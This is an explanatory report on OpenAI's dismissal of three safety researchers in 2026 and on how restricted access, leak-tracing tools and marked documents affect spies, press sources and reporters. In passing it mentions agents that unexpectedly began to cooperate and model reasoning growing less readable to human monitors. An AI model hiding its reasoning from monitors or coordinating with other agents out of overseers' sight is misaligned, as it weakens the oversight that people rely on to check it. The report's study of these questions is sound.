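OpenAI responded on X on 9 October. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, the Associated Press reported. The company also gave reporters an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had written two days earlier, before the researchers posted their letter. In the memo, the leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees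 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI explained the firings slightly differently to two news organizations. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, in NPR's paraphrase, which suggests that some of it involved that work. But Forlini noted that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Fortune. The difference may be only in wording, but it matters for Korbak, who says METR was the only reason he heard.

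| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Missing from OpenAI's statements of 1 and 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied monitorability; technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Which messages or conversations, and which rule they broke |
| Balesni | Tested models for misaligned behavior; worked with other companies on monitorability | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | What he shared, and with whom |
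| Wang | Program manager; co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | How often it happened, and whether her account of the access is right |

### Korbak and METR

Korbak's job included helping METR understand what OpenAI's agents had done, and someone in that position can easily say too much. Suppose an evaluator asks why a group of agents began to cooperate, and the answer involves a change in how the company trained them. The company's contact could explain the change and reveal a training method, or leave it out and let the evaluator publish a wrong conclusion. Asking a manager would be safer, but METR and Redwood had only six days of access, so a late answer could have been almost as bad as none.

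The researchers wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". They said Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies as they stood, which is a claim of good faith but doesn't rule out that he broke a rule by mistake. They denied without qualification that they were The Information's source.

OpenAI insists that the policies were clear. Both sides could be right, because a company may have a clear rule that employees need permission to share confidential information but no settled procedure for getting that permission during an emergency. An employee who has to answer an evaluator that afternoon then has to guess whether the job itself counts as permission. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents, which makes it easier to believe that some of its other procedures were unsettled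 too.

METR knows what Korbak sent, since it received whatever he shared, but it declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked. METR depends on AI companies for access to their systems and had presumably agreed to keep some of what it learned confidential, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

### Balesni and the talks with other companies

Balesni also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter's account of his outside contacts is mostly about commitments to keep models monitorable. Companies have a reason to make such commitments together. If hidden reasoning improves performance, a company that gives it up may fall behind unless its rivals do too.

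It is hard to negotiate an agreement like this without revealing anything. Suppose several companies discuss a limit on how much reasoning a model may do before it has to write something people can read. A company that argues for a high limit hints to its rivals that it is building a model that needs one, even if its negotiator has removed every technical detail from the documents.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing materials, checked in with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives. He understood that senior people supported it. This is a stronger defense than Aschenbrenner's, which relied mainly on what colleagues normally did. But executives who supported the project had not necessarily approved every document, and they might still have been unhappy with what went into the talks.

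Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. He invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with specific concerns, but predicted that it would not because he considered the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that the stated reasons hid the real ones. His former managers could presumably say whether he had kept them informed, but their messages from the time would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

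### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang, whose account involves no outside organization, says an executive had delegated access to an email account to her for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, with nothing to show which inbox an email was meant for. She says she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

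An executive's inbox may contain plans, legal advice and personnel matters that few employees should see, so OpenAI had good reason to investigate. But if Wang's account is accurate, the company's mistake caused the problem and she reported it promptly, as most employers would want. Firing someone who reports accidental access discourages colleagues from reporting it when it happens to them.

OpenAI's claim of repeated violations would weaken Wang's account if it means that she knowingly opened several of the executive's emails. Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because email systems commonly log who opened what and her requests to IT should have left dated records. OpenAI could confirm or correct it without revealing anything about its models, although it may have privacy or legal reasons not to do so publicly.

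### Whether they leaked to the press

No public evidence shows that any of the three was The Information's source. They deny it and say they do not know who was. In its statements of 1 and 9 October, OpenAI accused them of mishandling information, which is a broader charge, but not of talking to a reporter.

The researchers' motives are unclear. They argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. This is plausible, since companies have less reason to promise to avoid a technique if they read that a rival may already be using it. But someone worried about unreadable AI reasoning might also want the public to hear about it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), which carries the Journal's second story, presents the three as having fought to keep AI systems' workings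 visible and let outsiders examine them, and an investigator could see that as a motive to leak.

The Signal chats are weak evidence that someone was The Information's source, because Greenblatt is a researcher and not a journalist. How weak depends on how common such chats are among safety staff. If 50 people knew about the technique and one of them talked to The Information, each starts with a 2 percent chance of being the source. Suppose investigators then find that one of them has been messaging an outside expert on Signal. If the real source would have a 90 percent chance of having such chats and an innocent colleague only 5 percent, the probability that this person is the source rises to about 27 percent. If 60 percent of innocent colleagues have such chats, it rises only to about 3 percent. These percentages are made up, but the second case seems closer to the truth among people whose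 work involves talking to outside experts.

Information can also reach a reporter indirectly, if an employee tells an expert something in confidence and the expert mentions it to somebody who talks to the press. The employee could then truthfully deny being the reporter's source. OpenAI has published nothing to show that this happened, and no public evidence suggests that Greenblatt passed anything on.

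The investigation began as a search for a newspaper's source, but OpenAI then fired people on a different and vaguer charge. By Aschenbrenner's account, something similar happened to him when investigators searched all his records and found his planning document. A company can act on misconduct it finds while looking for something else. But people fired this way tend to remain suspected of the original offense, and readers who remember only that a leak inquiry ended in three firings will probably assume that OpenAI caught its leakers.

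### Whether they told outside experts too much

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni communicated with outside experts about their work. Balesni shared written materials, and Korbak had to discuss the break-in with METR. The two sides disagree about whether these communications included anything OpenAI had not agreed to release, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

The suspicion about model designs is the most serious, because a design that improves performance could be an algorithmic secret that rivals would copy. It is hard to assess because OpenAI has not said which details it believed Greenblatt received. If he learned only that monitorability had dropped, a competitor could do little with that information. A description of how Astra produces its reasoning would be much more valuable, and a researcher who shared it without permission would have leaked it, even if the recipient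 was trustworthy and the purpose was safety.

Balesni says he never shared OpenAI's intellectual property. But a company may also treat test results, release plans or the positions it takes in talks as confidential, and OpenAI's phrase, "sensitive information", could cover all of these. Both accounts could be true if he shared information of this kind but no intellectual property.

### Whether Signal was an unapproved channel

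OpenAI's case may be strongest on the use of unapproved channels, at least against whichever researchers exchanged the messages. The company complained on 1 October about conduct outside its established procedures, and the Journal's second story then described disappearing messages on personal phones. An employer can reasonably require staff to discuss sensitive work only on systems it controls, where it can keep records and cut off access when someone leaves. If OpenAI had such a rule, discussing that work on Signal would have broken it, however harmless the messages were.

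But the charge depends on what the rule was and how people followed it. The three say they worked within the norms of the time and were fired for conduct that had been considered normal a month earlier. If managers themselves used Signal to talk to outside experts, or knew that their staff did and never objected, a written ban would be a poor reason to fire someone without warning. A chat between friends about general ideas in AI safety would hardly need an approved channel. But researchers can easily slip from general ideas to a particular model, and once the messages have disappeared, nobody can show how far the conversation went.

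Wang's reported offense doesn't fit this charge. She says the reason OpenAI gave for firing her concerned only the inbox, and the account of the chats attributes them to "some" of the three researchers without saying which.

### Whether OpenAI punished their views

Several facts make the researchers' suspicion understandable. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that embarrassed OpenAI. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and the word became the slogan of a petition that more than a thousand AI company employees signed in July. OpenAI fired all three within days of each other and, by their accounts, gave each a different reason. A single investigation of all three could be an innocent explanation for the timing, but it wouldn't explain why the company gave Korbak nothing in writing.

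Yet the researchers' opinions were not unusual inside the company. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. They also quote a senior colleague they call Jakub, presumably chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Balesni believed that senior executives supported his work on the subject. If OpenAI had wanted to punish such opinions, it could have punished hundreds of other people, some of them much more powerful.

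OpenAI may well have tolerated the researchers' opinions but objected to how they acted on them. A manager can agree that readable reasoning is important and still resent an employee who tells outsiders how quickly it is disappearing. The reasons Korbak and Balesni report for the firings concern this kind of contact. If OpenAI had authorized the contacts, it fired the researchers for doing their jobs, whatever it thought of their views. If they ignored a clear limit, it had grounds to discipline them, and many employers would have done the same.

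Most plausibly, the search for The Information's source turned up dealings with outside experts that OpenAI considered too free, and the company, already worried about leaks, no longer trusted the people involved. Fear of leaks would then be a bigger cause than hostility to safety research, though the effect on safety researchers may be much the same. This explanation fits Wang's dismissal least well, and much of it depends on one newspaper's reporting and brief statements from two parties in a dispute. A dated list of violations from OpenAI, or proof that it had kept other employees who did similar things, could overturn it.

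### What followed

OpenAI staff kept arguing about the dismissals in the following days, and several versions of events circulated. Wang wrote that the three were hearing of vague rumors inside the company meant to discredit them. The researchers had asked OpenAI to share their letter widely among employees, who could then have compared it with the rumors. The research leader's memo included a general promise not to punish staff for raising concerns, but employees could not tell from it whether a particular message to METR was safe to send.

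OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations partly settled the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside auditors. On 9 October OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and by 19 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, referred to its new "somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests that the evaluators were less a part of the company than its critics had hoped.

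Whether OpenAI followed the recommendation about monitorability is harder to judge. By the same date, the company had released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator would have to run the same tests on it and on earlier Astra models to compare how readable their reasoning is. Korbak had been doing related work when OpenAI fired him.

The researchers' request for written guidance would be easier to meet. OpenAI could tell employees which outside organizations they may talk to, which apps they may use to do so, and who must approve a document before it leaves the company. This would also protect OpenAI, because it could cite the specific rule the next time it accused someone of breaking a clear policy.

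## How restricted access affects spies and press sources

OpenAI has dismissed employees who knew something it wanted to keep private, and it has also tried to reduce how many people know such things. Spies and press sources can both be ordinary employees with ordinary access, so the same restriction may hinder both. But a spy usually wants files or methods that engineers elsewhere can use, while a press source may only need to remember what somebody said in a meeting.

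### What OpenAI changed

In July 2025, the Financial Times described OpenAI's new limits on access to information, relying on unnamed people close to the company. The main one is information tenting, which lets employees see a project's code and data only after the company has "read them in", a phrase borrowed from intelligence agencies. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, tenting meant that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another.

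OpenAI also requires employees to scan a fingerprint to enter some areas, and it keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. To protect model weights, it blocks other internal systems from reaching outside networks unless someone explicitly approves the connection. The company vetted staff more closely, tightened security at its data centers and hired Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the data company Palantir, as chief information security officer.

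It is unclear how well tenting covered OpenAI's code. The company kept most of its code in one large repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to the five people cited by AsiaOne. Calvin French-Owen, whose year at OpenAI overlapped with tenting and ended in June 2025, also described a "giant monorepo" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *15th July 2025*). OpenAI says that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the weights. If all of this is right, an engineer may have been forbidden to discuss a project at lunch but still able to read some of its code. Tenting would then have hindered employees who leaked by talking more than anyone trying to steal code.

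The shared repository was so dense that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. One person told AsiaOne's reporters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

### The DeepSeek allegation

OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, although its developer never sees the teacher's weights or learns how the teacher was trained.

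This can cost very little. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. Bribing an engineer would probably cost more and carry a much greater risk of prison.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of what he called knowledge theft by DeepSeek. McKay notes that this would be hard to prove because DeepSeek released its model but not its training data. Distillation typically breaks the terms of service of companies like OpenAI, but many AI developers do it anyway.

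Tenting, which restricts what employees may see, can't stop distillation, because the copying happens through a product that OpenAI sells to the public. To prevent it, a company has to look for suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer can ask, or hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that the overhaul was not a response to any single incident, according to the semiconductor trade site Design & Reuse. The timing supports this, since McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024, and in July of that year The Star carried a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations. DeepSeek's release may still have been a good reason to hurry, because it showed how soon a capable rival could bring out a competing model. Such a rival could also make good use of a stolen training method.

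### Other companies, and OpenAI since 2025

By November 2026 OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a later Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA. Meta's superintelligence lab was in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice presidents needed approval to visit.

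Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It had recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to apply. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists a rule that protects computers directly by letting staff devices run only approved programs.

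Much less is public about how Google DeepMind and xAI divide information among their staff. That is only weak evidence that they divide it less, since OpenAI had been tightening its controls for about a year before the Financial Times described them.

The companies are also trying to hire more people to look for insider threats. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that Revelio Labs, which collects employment data, counted 33 such openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. A former Secret Service agent said that the two companies were struggling to fill them. But OpenAI also dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, apparently in 2025, according to a report by The Information that Zafar recounts in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

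### Which measures hinder whom

| Measure | Effect on a spy | Effect on a press source |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Fewer employees worth recruiting, though one may be enough | Fewer people know the story, and each is a likelier suspect |
| Fingerprint access | Blocks borrowed badges and uninvited visitors | Small, since most sources are entitled to be where they are |
| Offline systems and approval for connections | Make it much harder to send out weights or code | Small, since a source can describe a problem from memory |
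| Staff vetting | Can expose false identities, debts and foreign ties | Small, since few sources plan to talk when they apply |
| Monitoring for unusual behavior | Can catch someone collecting files | Can flag someone gathering evidence of a danger |
| Tracing a published story | Almost none unless the stolen material appears in public | Large |
| Marked copies | Small unless investigators recover the stolen copy | Large if a reporter quotes or reproduces the text |

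Offline systems and caps on outgoing traffic both protect model weights, but neither stops a source from describing a test result. Offline systems are also now used to contain a company's own models. In 2026 OpenAI announced isolated testing environments for its more capable models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

Fingerprint scanners would have stopped Linwei Ding's colleague at Google from scanning in for him, but they can't show what people with access to a room will do with what they hear there.

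Vetting catches problems that exist when someone applies. Huxiu describes advice from security officers to look into candidates' finances and social ties, and even to give them lie-detector tests. US law forbids most private employers to use these tests in hiring. An employee who later talks to a newspaper because of a rushed safety test may have passed every check honestly. Vetting can also cast suspicion on people because of where they come from. Design & Reuse mentions concern that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry.

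Training targets spies more narrowly. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes counterintelligence training at OpenAI that includes warnings about honeypots, in which an agent uses romance to get close to a target. Employees who take such training may become warier of any friendly stranger who asks about work, including reporters. The effect on reporters is probably slight, since they normally say who they are.

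Monitoring can flag employees with safety concerns as well as spies. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator asks for skill with software that gathers security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the company and flags employees whose behavior suddenly changes. An employee who starts opening other teams' files may be stealing them, or may have noticed a safety problem and want to know whether managers were told. The software can detect the change in behavior, but investigators have to find out the reason for it.

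### From 1,000 people to 40

Reporters often want a second source before they publish a claim, whereas a spy agency can use a stolen file from one person. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose *k* people know about a project, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

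1 − 0.995ᵏ

and the chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.995ᵏ − *k* × 0.005 × 0.995ᵏ⁻¹

where the last term is the chance that exactly one person discloses it.

| | 1,000 people know | 40 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disclosure in a year | 99.3% | 18.2% |
| Chance of at least two | 96% | 1.7% |
| Possible suspects | 1,000 | 40 |
| Two-way variations needed to mark every copy | 10 | 6 |

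Reducing the group from 1,000 to 40 makes at least one disclosure about five times less likely and two disclosures more than fifty times less likely. On these assumptions, tenting hinders a careful reporter far more than a spy agency. The table overstates the reporter's chances, because the two people would have to disclose the same thing to the same newspaper. However, a reporter who obtains an internal document may not need a second person, which is one reason companies worry so much about documents.

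The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that people decide independently whether to disclose. People who work on the same project hear about the same decisions, and one source may introduce a reporter to another source. Suppose nobody discloses anything in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a dispute over safety gives everyone who knows about the project a 5 percent chance of disclosing something. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent a year. With 40 people, the chance of at least two disclosures in a year picked at random is 6 percent instead of 1.7 percent. With 1,000 people it is about 10 percent. Tenting then lowers the chance of at least two sources only from 10 percent to 6 percent, so it helps the company much less than in the first calculation.

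Tenting works well against people who leak for reasons their colleagues don't share, such as carelessness or a private grudge. It works much less well when a whole team is alarmed, which is when the public may have the most to learn from a leak.

The calculation also fits spies poorly, because they choose whom to approach. If a spy can approach 20 people before someone reports it, and each has a 2 percent chance of agreeing to help, the chance of recruiting at least one is about 33 percent. That chance is the same whether 40 people know the secret or 1,000, provided the spy can find out who they are. A smaller group is still easier to watch, but the company also has to keep the members' names secret.

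The 0.5 percent figure could fall when the group shrinks, because an employee who would be one of 40 suspects has more reason to keep quiet than one of 1,000. If fear of being identified lowered each person's chance of talking to a reporter to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one disclosure among the 40 would fall to about 4 percent. A spy would have less to fear from a small pool of suspects than a press source would, because the company might never learn that information had been taken.

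Tenting also hides a project's details better than it hides how staff feel. Anyone at OpenAI could have told the Financial Times about tenting, since everyone had to work under it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources despite the companies' access limits.

### Tracing a story back to its source

OpenAI's investigators reportedly use a special version of ChatGPT that searches staff messages (Palazzolo, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, The Information, early 2026). When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, investigators give the text to the tool. It finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them.

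The Decoder suggested that the tool might be related to an AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes that agent as a way for employees to analyze company data. The agent draws on Slack, Google Docs and the note-taking program Notion, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. The link is a guess, but an agent with this kind of access could plausibly do most of what the tool does.

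A tool that reads Slack would cover much of what OpenAI's staff write to each other. Palazzolo reported in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* that former employees described everyone at the company as constantly using Slack to discuss work. French-Owen said the company did not use email, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed and X obsession*. The tool would not cover conversations in person or on private phones, and in September 2026 investigators asked three researchers to unlock their private phones.

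The search begins with a news story, so it can find a reporter's source but will almost never find a spy, whose employer has strong reasons to keep the information secret. A company could use the same access logs to look for theft, but it would have to search for unusual downloads instead of matching text. Internal AI tools can also help the person the company is trying to catch. Prosecutors say Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, used such a tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

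Searching for a leaker by checking who had access can also point to the wrong person. Suppose an article contains three secret details, each discussed in a different Slack channel with 300 members, at a company of 3,000. If membership of one channel has nothing to do with membership of the others, about three employees will belong to all three channels and look like the obvious suspects. But if the reporter had three sources, one from each channel, all three suspects may be innocent. The overlap becomes more misleading when a reporter takes more care to gather information from different people.

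Marked copies avoid some of this guesswork. A company picks several places in a document where either of two wordings would work, such as "begin" and "start", and gives each recipient a different combination. Six places give 2⁶, or 64, combinations, enough for 40 recipients, and ten places give 1,024, enough for 1,000. If the whole document appears online, investigators can tell from the wording whose copy it was.

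Reporters often quote only a few lines. If those lines include three of the marked places, investigators can narrow 40 recipients to about five, but 1,000 only to about 125. Tenting therefore makes even a short quotation dangerous to the person who supplied it. Reporters can protect a source by paraphrasing the whole document, and marked copies don't help when someone only describes a document. Two recipients who compare their copies will also notice the differences.

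### What restricted access costs

OpenAI's tenting slowed its own research. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing", but also said that the company later got better at giving people access to only what they needed. An engineer outside a tented project may spend weeks on a problem that someone inside has already solved, and neither will know whom to ask. Managers also have to decide in advance what each person needs, which is hard in research because useful ideas often come from unrelated projects.

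Executives who fear losing to a competitor may decide that this is too great a sacrifice. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reported. Employees who had complained about weak security had formed a similar impression. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organizations in the world.

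Restricted access can also make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose each person who can see a project has a 0.5 percent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw that everyone else has missed. By the formula used for leaks, reducing the group from 1,000 people to 40 lowers the chance that anyone spots it from 99.3 percent to 18.2 percent. The 40 would know the project better than most of the 1,000, so the real loss should be smaller. But they may also share the assumptions that produced the flaw, and they may have committed to a deadline.

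Restricting access is riskiest when it excludes safety staff. A researcher who checks whether models can deceive their users may need to know how the company trained those models, but can't ask to join a project without knowing it exists. No public account appears to describe OpenAI shutting a safety team out of a tented project, so this is a risk rather than a documented harm. OpenAI could reduce the risk by admitting a safety reviewer to every project from the start.

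A safety reviewer with access to many restricted projects would be unusually exposed to suspicion after a leak. Suppose a company has 25 projects with 40 people each, and one safety reviewer belongs to all of them. If details of three projects reach the press, the reviewer may be the only person who had access to all three, even though a different member of each team leaked them. A reviewer worried about this might stop opening documents that the job doesn't strictly require, to keep their name out of the access logs, and would then notice fewer problems.

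Anthropic has let some outsiders in while restricting its own staff's access. In October 2026 it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR can therefore look for problems that nobody at the company has thought to mention. But if a company hides a project from most of its staff, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access will miss it too, unless the company gives the evaluator a list of such projects and access to the ones that matter.

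## Whether reporters lost their sources

Reporters kept publishing inside information about Meta and OpenAI after every crackdown. Nobody appears to have measured whether they would have published more if the companies had done nothing. The available evidence is indirect: the stories, reporters' accounts of their sources, and research, much of it from outside the AI industry, on people who are afraid to speak up.

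### How a crackdown could change the news

A crackdown on leaks could mean that fewer people talk to reporters, but it can also change who talks. A reporter who loses a contact inside OpenAI may turn to someone who left last year, whom the company can no longer fire, or to an investor who has seen its accounts. Former staff know how the company used to work and investors know about its revenue, but neither is likely to hear about a safety test that failed last week. A newspaper could therefore print as many stories as before while telling readers less about current dangers.

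Sources who keep talking may be more careful, such as by meeting a reporter in person instead of sending messages, or describing a memo instead of photographing it. The reporter would then have less proof, and the company could deny the story more easily. Other employees may decide that secrecy is no longer worth the trouble and criticize the company under their own names, probably after leaving.

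All of these changes could happen without a crackdown. For instance, the number of former employees grows every year, and people may speak more openly because the public has become more worried about AI.

### What appeared after each crackdown

Meta fired about 20 people for leaking in February 2025. In May, The Wall Street Journal cited anonymous Meta engineers who doubted that a large model called Llama 4 Behemoth was ready. In August, Reuters described a 200-page internal document that let Meta's chatbots engage children "romantically or sensually". The source was an anonymous Meta employee, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases kept by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. In October, Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* quoted an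 internal memo about the cuts.

The firings did not stop leaks of documents or opinions. But the layoff memo is weaker evidence of this than the chatbot rules, because the hundreds of people who lost their jobs had little left to fear from Meta, and companies sometimes give such memos to reporters themselves. The words "reviewed by Bloomberg News" do not show who provided the memo.

Comparing before and after is harder for OpenAI, because tenting began around the summer of 2024 and became public a year later. AIWI lists seven OpenAI cases from March 2025 to February 2026, all after the first changes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. In December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. WIRED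 had four sources, by AIWI's count. It also saw a Slack message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Some stories reveal almost nothing about their sources. Platformer's exclusive *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which AIWI dates to February 2026, attributes the news only to what "Platformer has learned". OpenAI's investigators feed articles into a search tool, which gives reporters who know this a good reason to be vague.

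The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left and founded companies, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). This fits a shift toward former insiders as sources, but it is weak evidence of one, because a reporter investigating Altman's past would have gone to his former colleagues anyway.

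One dispute at OpenAI produced stories before and after the 2026 dismissals. Employees were unhappy about the company's links to Leading the Future, a political campaign group to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million. In June, Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* described a tense staff meeting about this, attributing the account to one employee. On 2 October, the day after news of the dismissals broke, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on the same dispute using a set of internal Slack messages. The messages were stronger evidence than one employee's account, but whoever supplied them may have done so before learning of the dismissals.

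A story from 4 December is better evidence that OpenAI's staff still leak, because it appeared two months after the dismissals. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told employees to treat revenue as their "North Star" before it sells shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, writes that the instruction came in a memo from Brockman. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, adds that the company was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets, information it is unlikely to have wanted investors to read.

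| Date | Subject | How the story's sources were identified | Who probably knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Shorter safety tests at OpenAI | Eight people familiar with the testing | Testers and safety staff |
| August 2025 | Meta's rules for chatbots | An anonymous employee and a document | Staff in several departments |
| October 2025 | Job cuts at Meta | A memo | At least the 600 people affected |
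| December 2025 | OpenAI's economic research | Four people and a Slack message | The research team and readers of the message |
| February 2026 | End of an OpenAI team | No description | Its seven members and many colleagues |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's political links | One employee | Everyone at the meeting |
| October 2026 | The same dispute | Slack messages | Everyone in those conversations |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's revenue goal | A memo | Probably most of the company |

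Fairly large groups of employees knew about most of these subjects. The Information's September 2026 article about Astra, however, described a secret technique, which showed that reporters could still learn about closely guarded work long after tenting began. The October and December stories, which came after the dismissals, were about politics and revenue.

AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them related to AI safety. It says these disclosures outnumbered all the named cases it had documented in almost a decade. Many people were evidently still willing to talk anonymously, but the number of anonymous sources could have been rising or falling, because AIWI selected the cases and gives no comparable count for earlier years.

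The 16 safety cases are also a mixed group. One relied on a former Pentagon contracting official, and another on federal employees who described how the government used an AI model. Six of the 16 involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and two involved Meta. xAI had a run of scandals during those months and its staff had more to report, so the difference doesn't show that Meta's firings worked.

### What reporters say about their sources

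Ronan Farrow, who wrote the New Yorker investigation with Andrew Marantz, believes people have become much more willing to talk about Altman's honesty, some of them on the record. He said so in the Decoder podcast interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. His view is evidence against a general silence around OpenAI. However, someone who will discuss Altman's character may still refuse to discuss an unreleased model, and former colleagues can talk about Altman without risking a job at OpenAI.

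Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a writer who covered Edward Snowden's documents for The Guardian, reports that whistleblowers usually approach the press as a last resort. Almost all first raise their concerns informally and then try an official channel. If employees at AI companies behave the same way, a crackdown could reduce or increase the number who go to the press. It would make employees more afraid to call a reporter, but if it also made them afraid to complain to a manager, some would lose an alternative that might have kept them from doing so. The writer admits that reporters benefit when companies ignore whistleblowers.

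No reporter who covers AI companies appears to have published a comparison of their sources before and after a crackdown. In their letter describing fear at OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues do not mention anyone who stopped talking to a reporter.

### Critics who speak under their own names

Several insiders have gone public without a reporter. When Jacob Coxon announced on X in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's dismissals cannot explain these statements, because the dismissals came about three weeks later and at a different company.

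A named critic is easy for readers to assess but often reveals less than an anonymous source. The passages Huamani quotes from Coxon's posts contain opinions and forecasts but no internal test results. If anonymous sources stopped talking to reporters and named critics replaced them, the public would hear more warnings but see less of the evidence behind them.

People who go public do not always become press sources. Korbak, Balesni and Wang posted their accounts on X, but none of them responded to NPR's interview requests. News stories quoted them by name although they had not spoken to the reporter.

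Companies can also restrain people who have left. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical book, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at an event in London, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. Former employees who are still deciding whether to speak may be deterred by her example.

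### What happened to government sources

Better evidence of how fear affects sources comes from a US government leak investigation. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, while investigating a contractor accused of leaking classified material. They took her phone, laptops and other devices. About three months later, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press interviewed more than a dozen reporters and editors about the effects and published the results in *Journalists say unprecedented FBI raid on reporter's home will have 'widespread ramifications'* (2026).

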